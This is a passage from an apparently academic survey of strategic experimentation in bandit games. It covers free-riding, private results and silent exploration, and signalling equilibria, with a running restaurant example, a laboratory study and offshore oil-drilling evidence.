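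Whether the others would carry out the threat depends on how much good news raises the belief. In Bolton and Harris's model, payoffs fluctuate constantly, so good news is frequent but each piece of it raises the belief only slightly. The belief stays in a range where nobody would explore alone, so the others are willing to stop. Hörner and colleagues show that players can then get as close as they like to the joint optimum if they can revise their choices often enough. In one of their numerical examples, with five players, a single player would stop exploring at a belief of 0.45. Players stop at 0.40 in the symmetric Markov equilibrium and at 0.27 in the joint optimum, which strategies with punishment can approach.

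If good news comes as occasional successes that are not conclusive, the result depends on how much a success raises the players' belief. They can still approach the joint optimum if a success at the joint cut-off leaves the belief no higher than the single-player cut-off. If the belief rises above that, the player who skipped might want to explore on her own, so the threat is weaker and only partly overcomes free-riding.

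A conclusive success removes the threat, because everyone then uses the risky arm forever and nobody needs anyone else's results. Exploration therefore stops at the single-player cut-off again. The best equilibrium still improves on the Markov ones, because all players explore at full effort until that cut-off and so finish their trials sooner, though they make no more of them in total.

### A laboratory test

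Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested these predictions on 100 people at the University of New South Wales. The participants played in groups of two or three, and each group played six games. The safe arm paid 10 points a second. A good risky arm paid 2,500 points at random times, on average once every 100 seconds, and a bad one paid nothing. The risky arm had a one-half chance of being good. Each game ended at a random time, after two minutes on average.

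Everyone could see the choices and payoffs of the others in their group. In half of the groups, all members' risky arms had the same quality, so they could learn from one another. In the other half, chance determined the quality of each member's arm separately, so the others' results were irrelevant. All groups faced the same six sets of random draws.

| Average for each kind of group | Pairs, same arm | Pairs, separate arms | Threes, same arm | Threes, separate arms |
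|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent exploring before a success | 59% | 82% | 54% | 84% |
| The same, at beliefs where theory predicts free-riding | 51% | 78% | 51% | 78% |
| Plays that followed a simple cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |
| Time before a success with exactly one player exploring | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
| Final payoff in points | 1,236 | 1,031 | 1,420 | 981 |

The first row alone does not prove free-riding, because players who see more failures should give up sooner anyway. The second row is a better test because it compares players with similar beliefs, between the single-player cut-off of 0.23 and about 0.35. In that range, a lone player should explore all the time, and so should players in the best equilibrium that Hörner and colleagues describe, but in any Markov equilibrium at least one player free-rides. The low rate of cut-off play and the long spells with one explorer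 also look more like turn-taking than like the best equilibrium.

The weakness in this evidence is that players with a shared arm also explored less at more optimistic beliefs, where in theory nobody has a reason to free-ride. Pairs with a shared arm explored 68% of the time at these beliefs, compared with 90% for pairs with separate arms. If players were free-riding for strategic reasons, the gap should be wider at the beliefs where they have a reason to free-ride. It was significantly wider in pairs, but not in groups of three.

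Players also had little to gain by finding the best equilibrium. Its expected payoff in pairs is 1,699 points per player, compared with about 1,690 in the Markov equilibria and 1,621 for someone learning alone, so most of the benefit comes from having a partner. Hoelzemann and Klein found no encouragement effect, as theory predicts when a success is conclusive. Below the single-player cut-off, people who shared an arm explored less than those who did not, although those who did not still explored more than half of the time when they should have stopped.

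### Waiting for a neighbour's oil well

Oil companies face the same problem with much more money at stake. Hendricks and Porter (1996), in *The Timing and Incidence of Exploratory Drilling on Offshore Wildcat Tracts*, studied 2,255 leases in the Gulf of Mexico that the US government sold between 1954 and 1979. A firm lost its lease if it didn't start exploring within five years. Neighbouring tracts often have similar geology, and a firm could see what its neighbours found.

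Their model is a war of attrition between two firms with neighbouring leases. Each lease is worth about $3.65 million (in 1972 dollars) on average if the firm drills now, and a well takes about three months. Waiting for a quarter costs 1% of that value, or about $37,000. If the neighbour drills in the meantime, the firm may learn that it should not drill. A well costs $1.5 million and half are dry, so this information is worth about $750,000. A firm is indifferent between drilling and waiting when the neighbour's chance of drilling is about 37,000/750,000, or 5% a quarter. If both firms drill at that rate, there is a 15% chance that neither starts before the twentieth and last quarter. A single owner of both leases would never wait beyond the second quarter.

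As expected, firms rushed to drill just before their leases expired. In areas with more than 20 leases, they drilled 32% of the tracts in the first year. They drilled 23% of the remaining tracts in the second year, 15% in the third and 17% in the fourth, but 30% in the fifth. For the sample as a whole, the quarterly drilling rate peaked in the last quarter before expiry. Firms never explored 24% of the tracts, although they had paid millions of dollars for many of them.

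A deadline can also cause a late rush for reasons unrelated to neighbours, such as firms holding out for a higher oil price. But real prices hardly changed for most of the period, and other patterns suggest that firms were learning from each other's wells. Early in a lease, a firm's own bid was a good predictor of whether it would drill. The bid became a weaker predictor as time passed, when firms seemed to rely more on the results of nearby wells. There was some evidence that firms delayed less where one firm held many of the leases in an area and so had more to gain from its own results. In the smallest areas, drilling often ended well before the deadline, which suggests that a few neighbours could sometimes coordinate.

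Firms may also have private information about their tracts. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, find that such firms tend to drill too much when they think an area is rich in oil and too little when they think it is poor. Bargaining over the value of the information can correct too little drilling but not too much, because firms have a reason to withhold what they know.

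Britain allowed more secrecy than the United States. A firm that drilled an exploration well in the North Sea could keep the result confidential for about five years, though news often leaked earlier. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) fits a model to drilling records from 1964 to 1990 and estimates that firms had a 64% chance of learning the result of a rival's well while it was still confidential. In simulations, removing the incentive to free-ride brought exploration forward by about a year and a half and raised the industry's surplus by 52%. Sharing all results while leaving the incentive to free-ride unchanged raised the surplus by 24%, because firms wasted fewer wells on areas that others knew to be poor.

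An actual change in the rules would affect both problems at once. Hodgson simulated confidentiality periods of different lengths and found that firms did best when results were published immediately. They gained 28% compared with the existing five-year period, because better-informed drilling more than made up for the extra free-riding. A period of seven and a half years also beat five, because firms had less to gain by waiting for their rivals' results. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how firms form their beliefs.

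## Exploring in silence and reporting once at the end

Ana and Ben are now back at separate tables. Each sees what the other orders but not how it turns out, and at the start of every evening they can send each other a message at no cost. Heidhues and colleagues study this game in their 2012 working paper and compare it with one in which results are public. With public results, players stop exploring at about the point where a single player would. Two players with private results can explore for as long as a planner would have them explore together, provided they start out optimistic enough and keep their results to themselves until an agreed date.

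In the running example, the planner wants ten trials in five joint rounds, while players with public results give up after seven or eight.

### Telling each other at once

Keeping results private does not by itself harm the players. Heidhues and colleagues prove that every equilibrium with public results has a counterpart with private results and messages, in which the players run the same trials in the same order.

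The players only have to report honestly. In the 2012 version, a message is any number between 0 and 1. A player who has just had a first success sends 1, and a player with nothing to announce sends a random number. Once either player has announced a success, both players order the new dish from then on, and later messages carry no information.

If Ana has had a success, she knows that the dish is good and doesn't care what Ben believes, so she is willing to tell him. If she has had only failures, she might want to claim a success so that Ben keeps ordering the dish at his own expense. But if he believes her, he will order it every evening no matter how his own plates turn out, and he will stop reporting. Ana would then learn nothing from watching him order and would have to learn alone, which is never better for her than telling the truth.

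Players with public results might use messages as a shared lottery to decide whose turn it is to explore. They can still do so here by putting the lottery in the odd decimal digits of their messages and their results in the even ones.

Honest and immediate reports also bring back the free-riding, so to do better, Ana and Ben have to wait.

### Five silent rounds

In the running example, the better plan goes like this.

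1. On each of the first five evenings, both players order the new dish, whatever has happened to them so far. They treat any messages as noise.
2. At the start of the sixth evening, each says truthfully whether they have had a success.
3. If either has, both order the new dish from then on. If neither has, both go back to the old one.

During the first five evenings, Ana learns nothing from Ben's orders, because he orders the new dish whether or not he has had a success. She updates her belief only from her own plates. Each evening of failure multiplies her odds by 0.8, whereas it would multiply them by 0.64 if she knew that Ben had failed too.

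| Start of evening | Belief of a silent player who has only failed | Belief if both players' failures were known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.545 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0.490 | 0.381 |
| 4 | 0.434 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 0.381 | 0.201 |
| 6 | 0.330 | 0.139 |

By the fifth evening, pooled failures would have lowered the belief below the single-player cut-off of 0.263, but a silent player's belief is still 0.381.

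Suppose for now that Ben will report on the sixth evening whatever Ana does, and that she is thinking of skipping the fifth. Because Ben has been silent, she doesn't know whether his four trials have all failed or he has already had a success. If they have all failed, the true pooled belief is 0.201. Ordering the dish alongside him would then be worth 0.054 to her and letting him order it alone would be worth 0.362, so she gains 0.308 by skipping. If he has had a success, the dish is good, and skipping makes her miss an evening that would have earned her 1 on average.

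After four failures of her own, she gives the first situation a probability of 77.5% and the second 22.5%. Her average gain from skipping is

0.775 × 0.308 − 0.225 × 1 = 0.014.

If the results were public, she would know that all eight trials had failed, and the gain would be the full 0.308. Ben's silence removes almost all of her temptation to free-ride, because he may be keeping quiet about a success.

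Ana's remaining temptation to skip disappears if she also loses Ben's results by skipping. From the fifth evening on, she expects 2.29 if she keeps to the plan. She expects 2.30 if she skips and still hears Ben's report, but only 0.64 if she skips and has to learn alone from then on. The outcome of Ben's five trials is worth far more to her at this point than the 0.24 she expects to lose on one more plate.

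### How a pause costs a player the report

In the three-stage game, Ana could punish Ben by keeping quiet at the end. Silence is not enough in the restaurant, because orders reveal results. On the sixth evening Ben will order the new dish if he has had a success and the old one if he hasn't, and Ana can see which he orders. To keep his results from her, he has to order the same dish in both cases.

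Heidhues and colleagues do this through Ben's beliefs. If Ana pauses on any evening from the second to the fifth, Ben takes it as proof that she has already had a success. He is then certain that the dish is good, so he orders it every evening and has nothing to report. Ana has had only failures, so she knows his certainty is unfounded. She learns nothing from his orders and must explore alone or give up.

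A pause on the first evening is a separate case because the player has made no trial, so the pause can't be a sign of success. Under the working paper's definition of equilibrium, Ben also can't change his belief when there was nothing for Ana to learn. He responds more mildly, by telling her honestly how his first plate was, and they continue as they would if results were public. In the running example, Ana can then expect at most 3.60 over the whole game, compared with 3.98 if she keeps to the plan.

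The proof requires an optimistic prior only because of this first evening. The plan always works above the myopic cut-off, because the first trial then earns money on average. It also works at some priors below the cut-off. In the example, the cut-off is 0.5 and a prior of about 0.36 is enough. If each player had one free look at the risky arm before the start, as Ana and Ben have in the three-stage game, the plan would work at every prior at which the planner would want both of them to explore.

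Pauses are a problem only because they can be temporary. Some models assume that a player who goes back to the safe arm must stay there. Heidhues and colleagues point out that nobody can free-ride in such a game. A player who explores gives up the safe arm for one trial and learns from two, which is the same trade-off the planner considers, and a player who stops gains nothing from later trials. But Hörner and Skrzypacz note that the assumption is restrictive, because players who have stopped would sometimes want to return to the risky arm.

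### Would anyone read a pause that way?

A player who has had a success has no reason to pause. Yet when Ana pauses, Ben concludes that she has had a success, the only explanation under which her choice makes no sense. The plan depends on his drawing this conclusion.

Bayes' rule allows this because the plan gave the pause a probability of zero. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that Ben might think Ana has obviously made a mistake, and that only someone who already knew the dish was good would be so careless. They concede that this belief may seem "somewhat unusual" and that their construction "hinges crucially" on it.

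Renault and colleagues call such beliefs unreasonable and exclude them from their own work. They object that Ben becomes certain that Ana has made a choice that is worse for her than the alternative, whatever anyone else does. Most of the stricter definitions of equilibrium rule this out. If Ben infers anything from a pause, it should be that Ana's trials so far have failed.

Under that more natural reading, the punishment no longer works. If Ben has had five failures and thinks that Ana has had four, he goes back to the old dish, but if he has had a success, he orders the new one. Ana can therefore infer his results from his next order, even though she skipped a trial.

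### Pessimistic beliefs

The working paper answers this objection with a second equilibrium that requires pessimistic beliefs. A player who sees the other pause and is not yet certain that the arm is good must assume that all of the other player's earlier trials failed.

In this equilibrium, a pause ends the silence. Both players report honestly at the start of the next evening and then carry on as if results were public. Ana therefore keeps her access to Ben's results even if she pauses, so she needs another reason to explore. Heidhues and colleagues rely on her own belief declining slowly. If the prior is high enough, a player who has seen nothing but her own failures still has a belief above the myopic cut-off on the last silent evening. Each trial then earns more than it costs on average. If she paused, she would lose that income, and her continuation would be no better than under the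 plan.

Suppose the prior is 5/6 and everything else is as in the running example. The planner now wants seven joint rounds, or 14 trials, while a single player would make 12. Before the seventh round, a silent player with six failures has a belief of 0.567, so she expects to make money on the next plate. If she knew that Ben had also failed six times, her belief would be 0.256, which is below the single-player cut-off.

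Exploring in silence and reporting once at the end requires a much stronger condition on the prior. By the formula in the working paper, the threshold in the running example is about 0.83, compared with 0.36 for the equilibrium in which a pause counts as proof of success.

At the original prior of 0.6, the pessimistic version narrowly fails. By the fifth evening, Ana's trial is no longer worthwhile on its own, and if a pause only brings forward honest reports, she gains 0.014 by pausing. Heidhues and colleagues say that harsher responses would extend the range of priors for which the plan works, and the example supports this. If Ben sent only noise after a pause, Ana would have to wait for his next order to learn his results. This one-evening delay lowers her expected payoff from pausing on the fifth evening from 2.30 to 2.07, below the 2.29 she expects from the plan. For some priors below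 the threshold, the players can also agree on a shorter silence. They then fall short of the optimum but still explore more and do better than they could with public results.

The definition of pessimistic beliefs exempts a player who is already certain, so it allows another odd belief. Suppose that all 14 trials have failed and that Ana falsely announces a success. Ben believes her and orders the new dish on the eighth evening, while she orders the old one. He ought to realize at once that she has lied, since nobody with a success would order the old dish. If he did, he would order the new dish again only if his latest plate had been a success. Ana would have gained from lying, because she would have had a free trial worth about 0.3 to her. To prevent this, Heidhues and colleagues assume that Ben goes on believing her whatever she orders afterwards. The honest and immediate reports described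 earlier depend on the same assumption. It also appears in the 2015 journal article, and Renault and colleagues single it out for criticism.

This second difficulty would not arise if players could prove their successes, because nobody could then announce a false one. Heidhues and colleagues say that both versions of the plan would still work, because players who have succeeded are still willing to wait for the agreed date. The plan is therefore most convincing with pessimistic beliefs, verifiable successes and a high prior.

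### Stage length, number of players and success chance

With punishment through beliefs, the condition on the prior weakens as stages get shorter. If the players can revise their choices every hour instead of every evening, Ana saves very little by skipping the first trial, but she loses as much as before if the plan breaks down. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, for any prior above the planner's cut-off, the plan works if stages are short enough.

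Shorter stages don't help the version with pessimistic beliefs. That version works only if a player who learns alone stays optimistic for long enough, and with shorter stages she has more failures but learns less from each. As stages shrink, the threshold approaches the belief whose odds are 1 + 2/μ times the odds at the myopic cut-off, where μ is again the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good arm produces successes. For the running example, this limit is about 0.84.

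A larger group makes the pessimistic version easier to sustain. Pooled failures accumulate faster, so the planner wants fewer rounds, while each player's private belief falls at the same speed regardless of group size. With three diners, the threshold in the running example drops from 0.83 to 0.71, provided that the response to an early pause still deters players from pausing early.

That proviso is the difficulty with larger groups. The proof for two players relies on them always benefiting from seeing one extra result for free, which can fail with three or more players. Bad news from one free trial may lead the whole group to cancel its next joint round, and the group can lose more information from the cancelled trials than it gained from the free one. The symmetric plan is also cruder in a large group, because it can add or remove trials only a whole round at a time. Both problems go away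 if the chance of success at each stage is low enough, since a single failure then hardly changes anyone's belief. Short stages automatically make that chance low.

The 2015 article by Heidhues and colleagues keeps the main results but states them differently.

| | 2012 working paper | 2015 article |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration with public results | Total within one trial of the single-player number | Stops at the single-player cut-off, even with a mediator |
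| Messages needed with private results | Any number between 0 and 1 | Two possible messages are enough |
| Chance of success per stage | Restricted only for more than two players | Must not be too high |
| Type of equilibrium | Perfect Bayesian | Sequential |

A mediator here is a neutral third party who collects messages from the players and advises each of them what to do. The article shows that when results are public, free-riding persists even if a mediator arranges who explores and when, and the players don't explore past the point where one of them alone would stop. When results are private, they can explore past that point without a mediator, and each message can be as simple as "success" or "nothing yet".

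The last row of the table shows a late change. A discussion paper that Heidhues and colleagues issued in May 2015 already has the mediator and the two-valued messages but still refers to perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Sequential equilibrium is stricter about players' beliefs after an unexpected move, which have to be close to what they would conclude if everyone made every possible mistake with some tiny probability. This doesn't settle the argument over pauses, because the definition doesn't specify which mistakes are likelier. Ben may still suppose that successful players are much more careless than unsuccessful ones.

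### What the silence costs

Suppose Ana has a success on the first evening, but Ben doesn't hear about it until the sixth. In the meantime he may grow steadily more pessimistic about a dish that she knows to be good. The delay doesn't hurt him, because he still orders the new dish on the second through fifth evenings, just as he would have if she had told him at once.

The same is true of failures. Even if both players knew about every failed plate, a planner who has them explore together would still want all five rounds. No result could change the plan before the sixth evening, when the players report. Each therefore expects 3.98, the same as under a planner who saw every result and always had them explore together. The best plan, in which one of them sits out the fifth round, would give them only 0.003 more on average.

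In the three-stage game, by contrast, Ana's silence could make Ben pay for an unnecessary second trial. In the restaurant, Ben learns about the dish by eating it, and if it is good, he benefits from every order, even before he knows that it is good. Silence causes no loss when trying an option is the same act as using it, as when a clinic treats patients with a new drug. A laboratory study or a test well is a separate expense, so an unreported success leads others to pay for answers that someone already has.

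Silence also does harm if it lasts too long, and the equilibrium conditions do not guarantee that it will end at the right time. If Ben reads a pause as proof of success, Ana would lose his results by pausing, and that loss can be enough to keep her to a much longer plan. In the running example, eight silent rounds are also an equilibrium.

| Plan | Trials if all fail | Expected payoff per player |
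|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 7 | 3.31 |
| Two players, public results, no delays | 7 | 3.89 |
| Two players, five silent rounds | 10 | 3.98 |
| Two players, eight silent rounds | 16 | 3.65 |

The right amount of silence gains each player a modest 0.09 here, though the gain would be larger if players with public results also lost time waiting for each other to explore. With eight rounds, the players do worse than if they had shared everything and explored too little. Renault and colleagues note that the 2015 article also contains equilibria in which players explore more than is good for them.

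Complete silence would be wasteful from the start if the risky arm could also produce proof that it is bad, as when researchers find that what they are attempting is impossible. Heidhues and colleagues consider this case. Everyone should stop once there is such a proof, so players report it immediately and hold back only their successes. They are willing to report it because a player who knows that the arm is bad can expect nothing more from the game, whatever the others believe. The plan still requires ordinary failures to be discouraging, which they are if a good arm produces successes more often than a bad arm produces proofs.

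In this variant, Ben also has a sensible way to interpret a pause by Ana after the first round. He concludes that she has found proof that the arm is bad, and he stops exploring unless he has had a success himself. Ana then loses the trials she was hoping to learn from.

If everyone keeps to the plan, the players hardly need to talk. Instead of reporting, they could set aside one evening when each player orders the new dish only if they have had a success. Heidhues and colleagues argue that messages give players something to fall back on when one of them departs from the plan, because honest reports then lead to a continuation that is easy to work out. They left open what players would do if they could not send messages.

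## No messages: what choices reveal about results

Renault and colleagues study this question in a May 2026 paper forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*. Each evening Ana orders first and Ben second, and each still sees only the other's choice. A player who has had a success orders the new dish from then on, so if Ana goes back to the old one, Ben can infer that all her trials have failed. If she orders the new dish again, she may have had a success, or she may have failed and want Ben to think otherwise.

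Taking turns changes the benchmarks slightly. If results were public, the players would make exactly seven trials in any Nash equilibrium, because two players can no longer make the last trial at the same time. A planner can now see Ana's result before Ben orders, so the planner faces the same problem as one person who orders twice as often and discounts by √0.9, or about 0.949, between orders. In the running example, the joint cut-off is then 0.176 and the joint optimum is nine trials.

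### Exploring as if alone

Renault and colleagues begin with a simple Nash equilibrium. Both players order the new dish for the first seven evenings, whatever their results. Each would explore for the same length of time alone. On the eighth evening Ana orders the new dish only if she has had a success. Ben sees her order, and he chooses the new dish if either of them has succeeded. Otherwise both return to the old dish for good.

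During the first seven evenings, neither player learns anything from the other's orders. Each makes the trials that a lone player would make, then learns the outcome of the other's seven. If Ana stops early, Ben orders the new dish for ever, so she never learns his results. Stopping early would gain her nothing, so she keeps to the plan.

Because Ben's results are valuable to her, the plan can also keep her going for longer. Alone, she would stop after seven failures, when her belief is 0.239. But if the plan runs for three extra evenings, she gets the results of Ben's ten trials at the end. She expects to gain about 0.16 by carrying on, so the longer plan is still an equilibrium. With a fourth extra evening, she would expect to lose 0.34 by carrying on, so she would quit after seven failures.

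| Outcome in the running example | Trials if all fail | Average expected payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 7 | 3.31 |
| Public results, no delays | 7 | 3.90 |
| Joint optimum | 9 | 3.99 |
| Private results, seven evenings | 14 | 3.76 |
| Private results, ten evenings | 20 | 3.36 |

Both plans with private results involve more exploration than the joint optimum, yet they leave the players worse off than public results would. With ten evenings, a partner is worth almost nothing. Twenty trials is more than twice the optimum of nine, and Renault and colleagues find parameters that bring this ratio close to 2.3 in the December 2025 version of their paper.

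These plans are weak because Ben's threat is not credible. The December 2025 version also constructs an equilibrium that relies on a belief instead of a threat. It exists whenever the prior is at or above the single-player cut-off, but, as in the silent plan for the game with messages, Ben must take a pause by Ana as proof that she has succeeded.

### Reasonable beliefs

To exclude that reading, Renault and colleagues require beliefs to be "reasonable", which means that they follow two rules.

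1. When Ana orders the old dish, Ben concludes that all her trials so far have failed.
2. If she orders the new dish at her very next turn, he learns nothing from that order.

Suppose both players order the new dish for three evenings, and Ana orders the old one on the fourth. If Ben has also had three failures, his belief must now be 0.282, the correct value for six known failures. If Ana returns to the new dish on the fifth evening, he does not become more optimistic, because he already knows that she had no success. Only a further order of the new dish could make him more optimistic, and only if her strategy is to place it after a success but not after a failure.

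Bayes' rule and the players' strategies determine all other beliefs, so each pair of strategies has exactly one system of reasonable beliefs. If nobody randomizes, Ben's belief stays the same or falls with each choice he sees, until a choice convinces him that Ana has succeeded and his belief jumps to 1.

An equilibrium with reasonable beliefs always exists, though the players may have to randomize. In such an equilibrium, Ana can pause without making Ben think the dish is good. If she keeps exploring when a lone player would stop, she must have another motive.

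### The encouragement cut-off

That motive is to make Ben explore. Suppose he has just gone back to the old dish, so Ana knows that he has had no success, and she is about to give up too. If she does, nobody explores again. But if she orders the new dish, Ben takes this as a sign that she has succeeded and orders it once more himself, so Ana learns from two trials after making only one of them.

At the belief p, her own trial earns 2p − 1 on average. It succeeds with probability 0.2p, and a success is worth 9 to her, as before. With probability 0.16p her trial fails and Ben's succeeds. She discovers this only when he orders the dish again, which costs her an evening, so his success is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. In total she expects

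2p − 1 + 0.2p × 9 + 0.16p × 8.1 = 5.096p − 1.

This is positive when p is above 0.196, which Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off and write as p̂. With g = λm − c for the average gain from a good arm, the general formula is

p̂ = (1−δ)c / [(1−δ)c + g(1 − δ + λδ(1 + δ − λδ))].

Alone, Ana would get only 3.8p − 1 from the trial and would stop at a belief of 0.263. Between 0.196 and 0.263, she is willing to explore only because Ben will follow.

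The encouragement cut-off, p̂, is close to the joint cut-off of 0.176 because the two calculations are similar. Ana pays for one trial and uses two results, while a planner pays for one trial whose result two people use. Renault and colleagues prove that p̂ is always higher than the joint cut-off, but that two more failures always take a belief of p̂ below it.

In Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect, a player explores to produce good news that others can see. Ana has no good news, and her order works only because Ben cannot see her results. He knows that she might try to mislead him, so in equilibrium he allows for this when he interprets her actions.

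### How long exploration lasts

Players never make fewer trials in total when results are private than when they are public. Renault and colleagues prove this for every Nash equilibrium, including those with unreasonable beliefs. Ana cannot rule out that Ben has succeeded, so her belief is at least as high as it would be if she knew that all his trials had failed. As long as the pair has made fewer than seven trials, each player's belief is therefore above 0.263, and neither would let exploration end for good.

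Exploration also has to end if the arm is bad. Ana and Ben cannot keep each other going for ever by treating the other's orders as evidence of success and their own failures as bad luck, because a player who orders the new dish regardless of her results gives the other no information. If both did so, each would eventually learn only from their own failures and become too pessimistic to continue.

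They also cannot alternate between stopping and starting forever. Each return to the old dish reveals earlier failures, and after 13 known failures the belief is below 1/11, or 0.091. A trial would then not be worthwhile even if it settled the question completely.

The limits are tighter for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomizes. Suppose a pure reasonable equilibrium ended after eight failed trials, the last of them Ben's, when the pooled belief is 0.201. Ana goes back to the old dish, and Ben is supposed to do the same. If he orders the new one instead, she must conclude that he has had a success, because his strategy has him order it only in that case. She then orders it too. Ben is now in the position that defines the encouragement cut-off of 0.196, and the belief is above that cut-off, so he gains by misleading her. Exploration therefore cannot end after eight trials, and the players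 make at least nine.

They also cannot go on much longer, because nobody explores at a belief below 0.196. Until Ben's behavior convinces Ana that he has succeeded, her belief is never higher than her own failures alone would make it. Nine failures take it from 0.6 to 0.168, so neither player makes more than nine trials. If Ana does not gain by misleading Ben for one evening, she does not gain by doing so for several, because each evening she grows more pessimistic and Ben accumulates more results that she could learn at once by pausing.

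In general, Renault and colleagues show that if the prior is above the single-player cut-off and the arm is bad, the number of trials in any pure reasonable equilibrium is at least the joint optimum minus two and at most twice the joint optimum. In the running example these limits are 7 and 18, and the argument above raises the lower limit to 9. The factor of two comes from the number of players, so with three players the upper limit would be three times the optimum.

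### Almost twice the optimum

The upper limit is tight because some pure reasonable equilibria come arbitrarily close to it. Renault and colleagues prove this by considering impatient players and a good arm that rarely succeeds. For example, suppose the discount factor is 0.5, the prior is 0.607, and a good arm pays 40 with probability 0.05. A trial still costs 1, so a good arm still earns 1 on average.

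Each player then explores for ten rounds, for a total of 20 trials if all of them fail. The joint optimum is 11 trials, and the players would make 10 if results were public.

Ben makes his tenth trial even though Ana has just made hers and her next order will tell him whether any of her trials succeeded, whatever he does now. The trial is worthwhile because his belief is still 0.494, just above the cut-off of 0.493. At that belief, he expects the trial almost to break even, and it gives him a small chance of learning something Ana does not know. The players are so impatient and successes so rare that the value of information is small and all the cut-offs lie close to the myopic one.

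For the same reason, the extra trials do little harm. Each player's expected payoff is about 0.430 in this equilibrium, compared with 0.431 when results are public and the players take turns without delay. The number of trials is a poor guide to the players' welfare when most of the extra ones nearly break even.

### Why the running example has no such equilibrium

The natural candidate for a pure equilibrium is for each player to explore whenever their belief is at least p̂, which would mean nine rounds and 18 trials in the running example. Renault and colleagues give an exact test of whether this is an equilibrium, and the result depends on the last trial.

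Before Ben's ninth trial, he has had eight failures and holds the belief 0.201. Ana has made nine trials and is about to reveal whether any succeeded. If one has, Ben's own result will make no difference to him, so the information from his trial is useful only if all nine of hers have failed. If the arm is good, that happens with probability 0.8⁹, or about 0.134. The trial is therefore worth

2p − 1 + 0.2p × 0.134 × 9 = 2.24p − 1,

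which is positive only above 0.446. At 0.201 he expects to lose 0.55, so he orders the old dish and waits for Ana's choice.

The test fails for every prior, given the costs, payoffs and discounting of the running example. Under the candidate strategy, a player always makes their last trial at a belief between 0.196 and 0.234, because one more failure has to take the belief below p̂. But Ben would need a belief of at least 0.291, even if Ana had made only one trial.

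This does not rule out every pure equilibrium at the prior of 0.6. Renault and colleagues think a complete description of the equilibria is probably out of reach, and their theorems do not settle this case. But they show that in any reasonable equilibrium, pure or mixed, exploration sometimes continues until the belief is no higher than p̂. From a prior of 0.6, the players therefore never make fewer than seven trials and sometimes make nine or more.

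### When players have to randomize

For some priors the theorems do rule out a pure reasonable equilibrium. In the running example these are the priors between 0.234 and 0.291.

With a prior of 0.265, the players would make one trial if results were public, while the joint optimum is three. Suppose Ana makes the first trial while Ben has the old dish. Her trial fails, which lowers her belief to 0.224.

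If her strategy is to stop at this point, Ben will take a second order as proof that the first trial succeeded and order the new dish himself. Since 0.224 is above 0.196, she would then want to order again and mislead him. If her strategy is to order again whatever happened, Ben learns nothing from the second order and stays with the old dish. She would then be exploring alone at a belief below 0.263, so she would prefer to stop.

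Randomizing solves the problem by making Ana's second order partly informative. The December 2025 version describes an equilibrium of this form. With the numbers used here, after a failure Ana orders again with probability 0.24. When Ben sees a second order, his belief rises from 0.265 to 0.369, which leaves him indifferent between the two dishes. He then orders the new one with probability 0.51, which leaves Ana indifferent about trying to mislead him.

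If the arm is bad, the players stop exploring after one trial about three times out of four. In the remaining cases they make two or three trials, which brings the overall average to 1.4. This is more than the one trial they would make with public results, but less than half of the joint optimum. Private results do not always prevent free-riding, because the lower limit near the joint optimum applies only to pure equilibria.

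This matters most when players are very patient. The joint optimum then usually involves many trials, so a shortfall of two trials would be negligible. But the candidate equilibrium fails its test in this case, and no pure reasonable equilibrium exists at priors close to the single-player cut-off, unless a good arm succeeds almost every time. The strongest evidence against under-exploration therefore comes from a class of equilibria that may not exist when long exploration is most valuable.

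### Quitting for good

In Renault and colleagues' game, a player can return to the risky arm after a pause, so Ana's persistence can bring Ben back. Earlier work on private results mostly assumed that players who stop can never return. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) uses the example of two drug companies that study related molecules. Each company decides when to abandon its project for good, and it sees whether the other is still working but not what the other has found.

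In this game, nobody explores when their belief is below the single-player cut-off. Ana can observe only Ben's exit, which is bad news. If she is about to quit, bad news would only confirm her decision, so the prospect of it gives her no reason to stay. Her only reason to keep working is that she might succeed herself, so she makes the same calculation as a player who is alone.

Ben's presence still affects how fast Ana's belief falls. In the symmetric equilibrium, nobody quits before the date at which a lone player would. From then on, each player who has not succeeded quits at a random time. Ana's continued failures make her more pessimistic, but Ben's continued presence makes her more optimistic, because the longer he stays, the more likely it is that he has succeeded. Unsuccessful players quit at a rate that makes these two effects cancel, so her belief stays at the cut-off while he remains.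 If the two projects are certain to be of the same quality, Ana's belief drops below the cut-off when Ben quits, and she quits at once unless she has already succeeded.

Rosenberg and colleagues find the opposite pattern when results are public and the projects' qualities are positively correlated. Each player is then willing to continue below the single-player cut-off as long as the other does too, because the other's success would make the player's own project more likely to be good. The game has many symmetric equilibria, which differ in how long the players continue.

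Even so, making results public does not necessarily increase the total number of trials. If the two projects share the same quality, pooled failures bring the players to the single-player cut-off in half the time. With private results, neither player quits until both have made as many trials as a lone player would, much as in Renault and colleagues' simple Nash equilibrium, but those trials partly duplicate one another. Klein and Wagner (2018) report in *Strategic Investment and Learning with Private Information* that the 2013 version of Rosenberg and colleagues' paper shows that public information is always better for welfare in this setting.

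Pauli Murto and Juuso Välimäki study a related game in discrete time and ask how well exits combine the players' private information as the number of players grows. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, Murto and Välimäki, too, argue that players in the symmetric equilibrium quit at the single-player cut-off when stages are very short.

### Waiting with private signals

Players can also start with private information and then decide when, if ever, to run a trial. In 1929 the German doctor Werner Forssmann pushed a thin tube through a vein in his arm and into his heart. Others had already developed the method and tested it on animals, but many believed it would kill a human. Wagner (2018) uses this story in *Who goes first?* to introduce a game in which everyone waits for a volunteer.

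Each player receives a private signal about an investment and chooses how long to wait before investing. The first to invest reveals to everyone whether the investment is good. A player who waits forgoes interest on the return she expects, but she avoids a loss if somebody else invests first and the investment is bad. More optimistic players have less reason to wait, so a player who has not yet invested gradually reveals that her signal was not very favorable.

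When the players are about equally well informed, they all become more pessimistic as time passes without an investment. They grow less likely to act, and the group invests too little. Wagner compares this with the best plan for players who cannot share their signals but want to maximize their combined payoff. That plan involves no waiting, since anyone whose signal is good enough should invest at the start.

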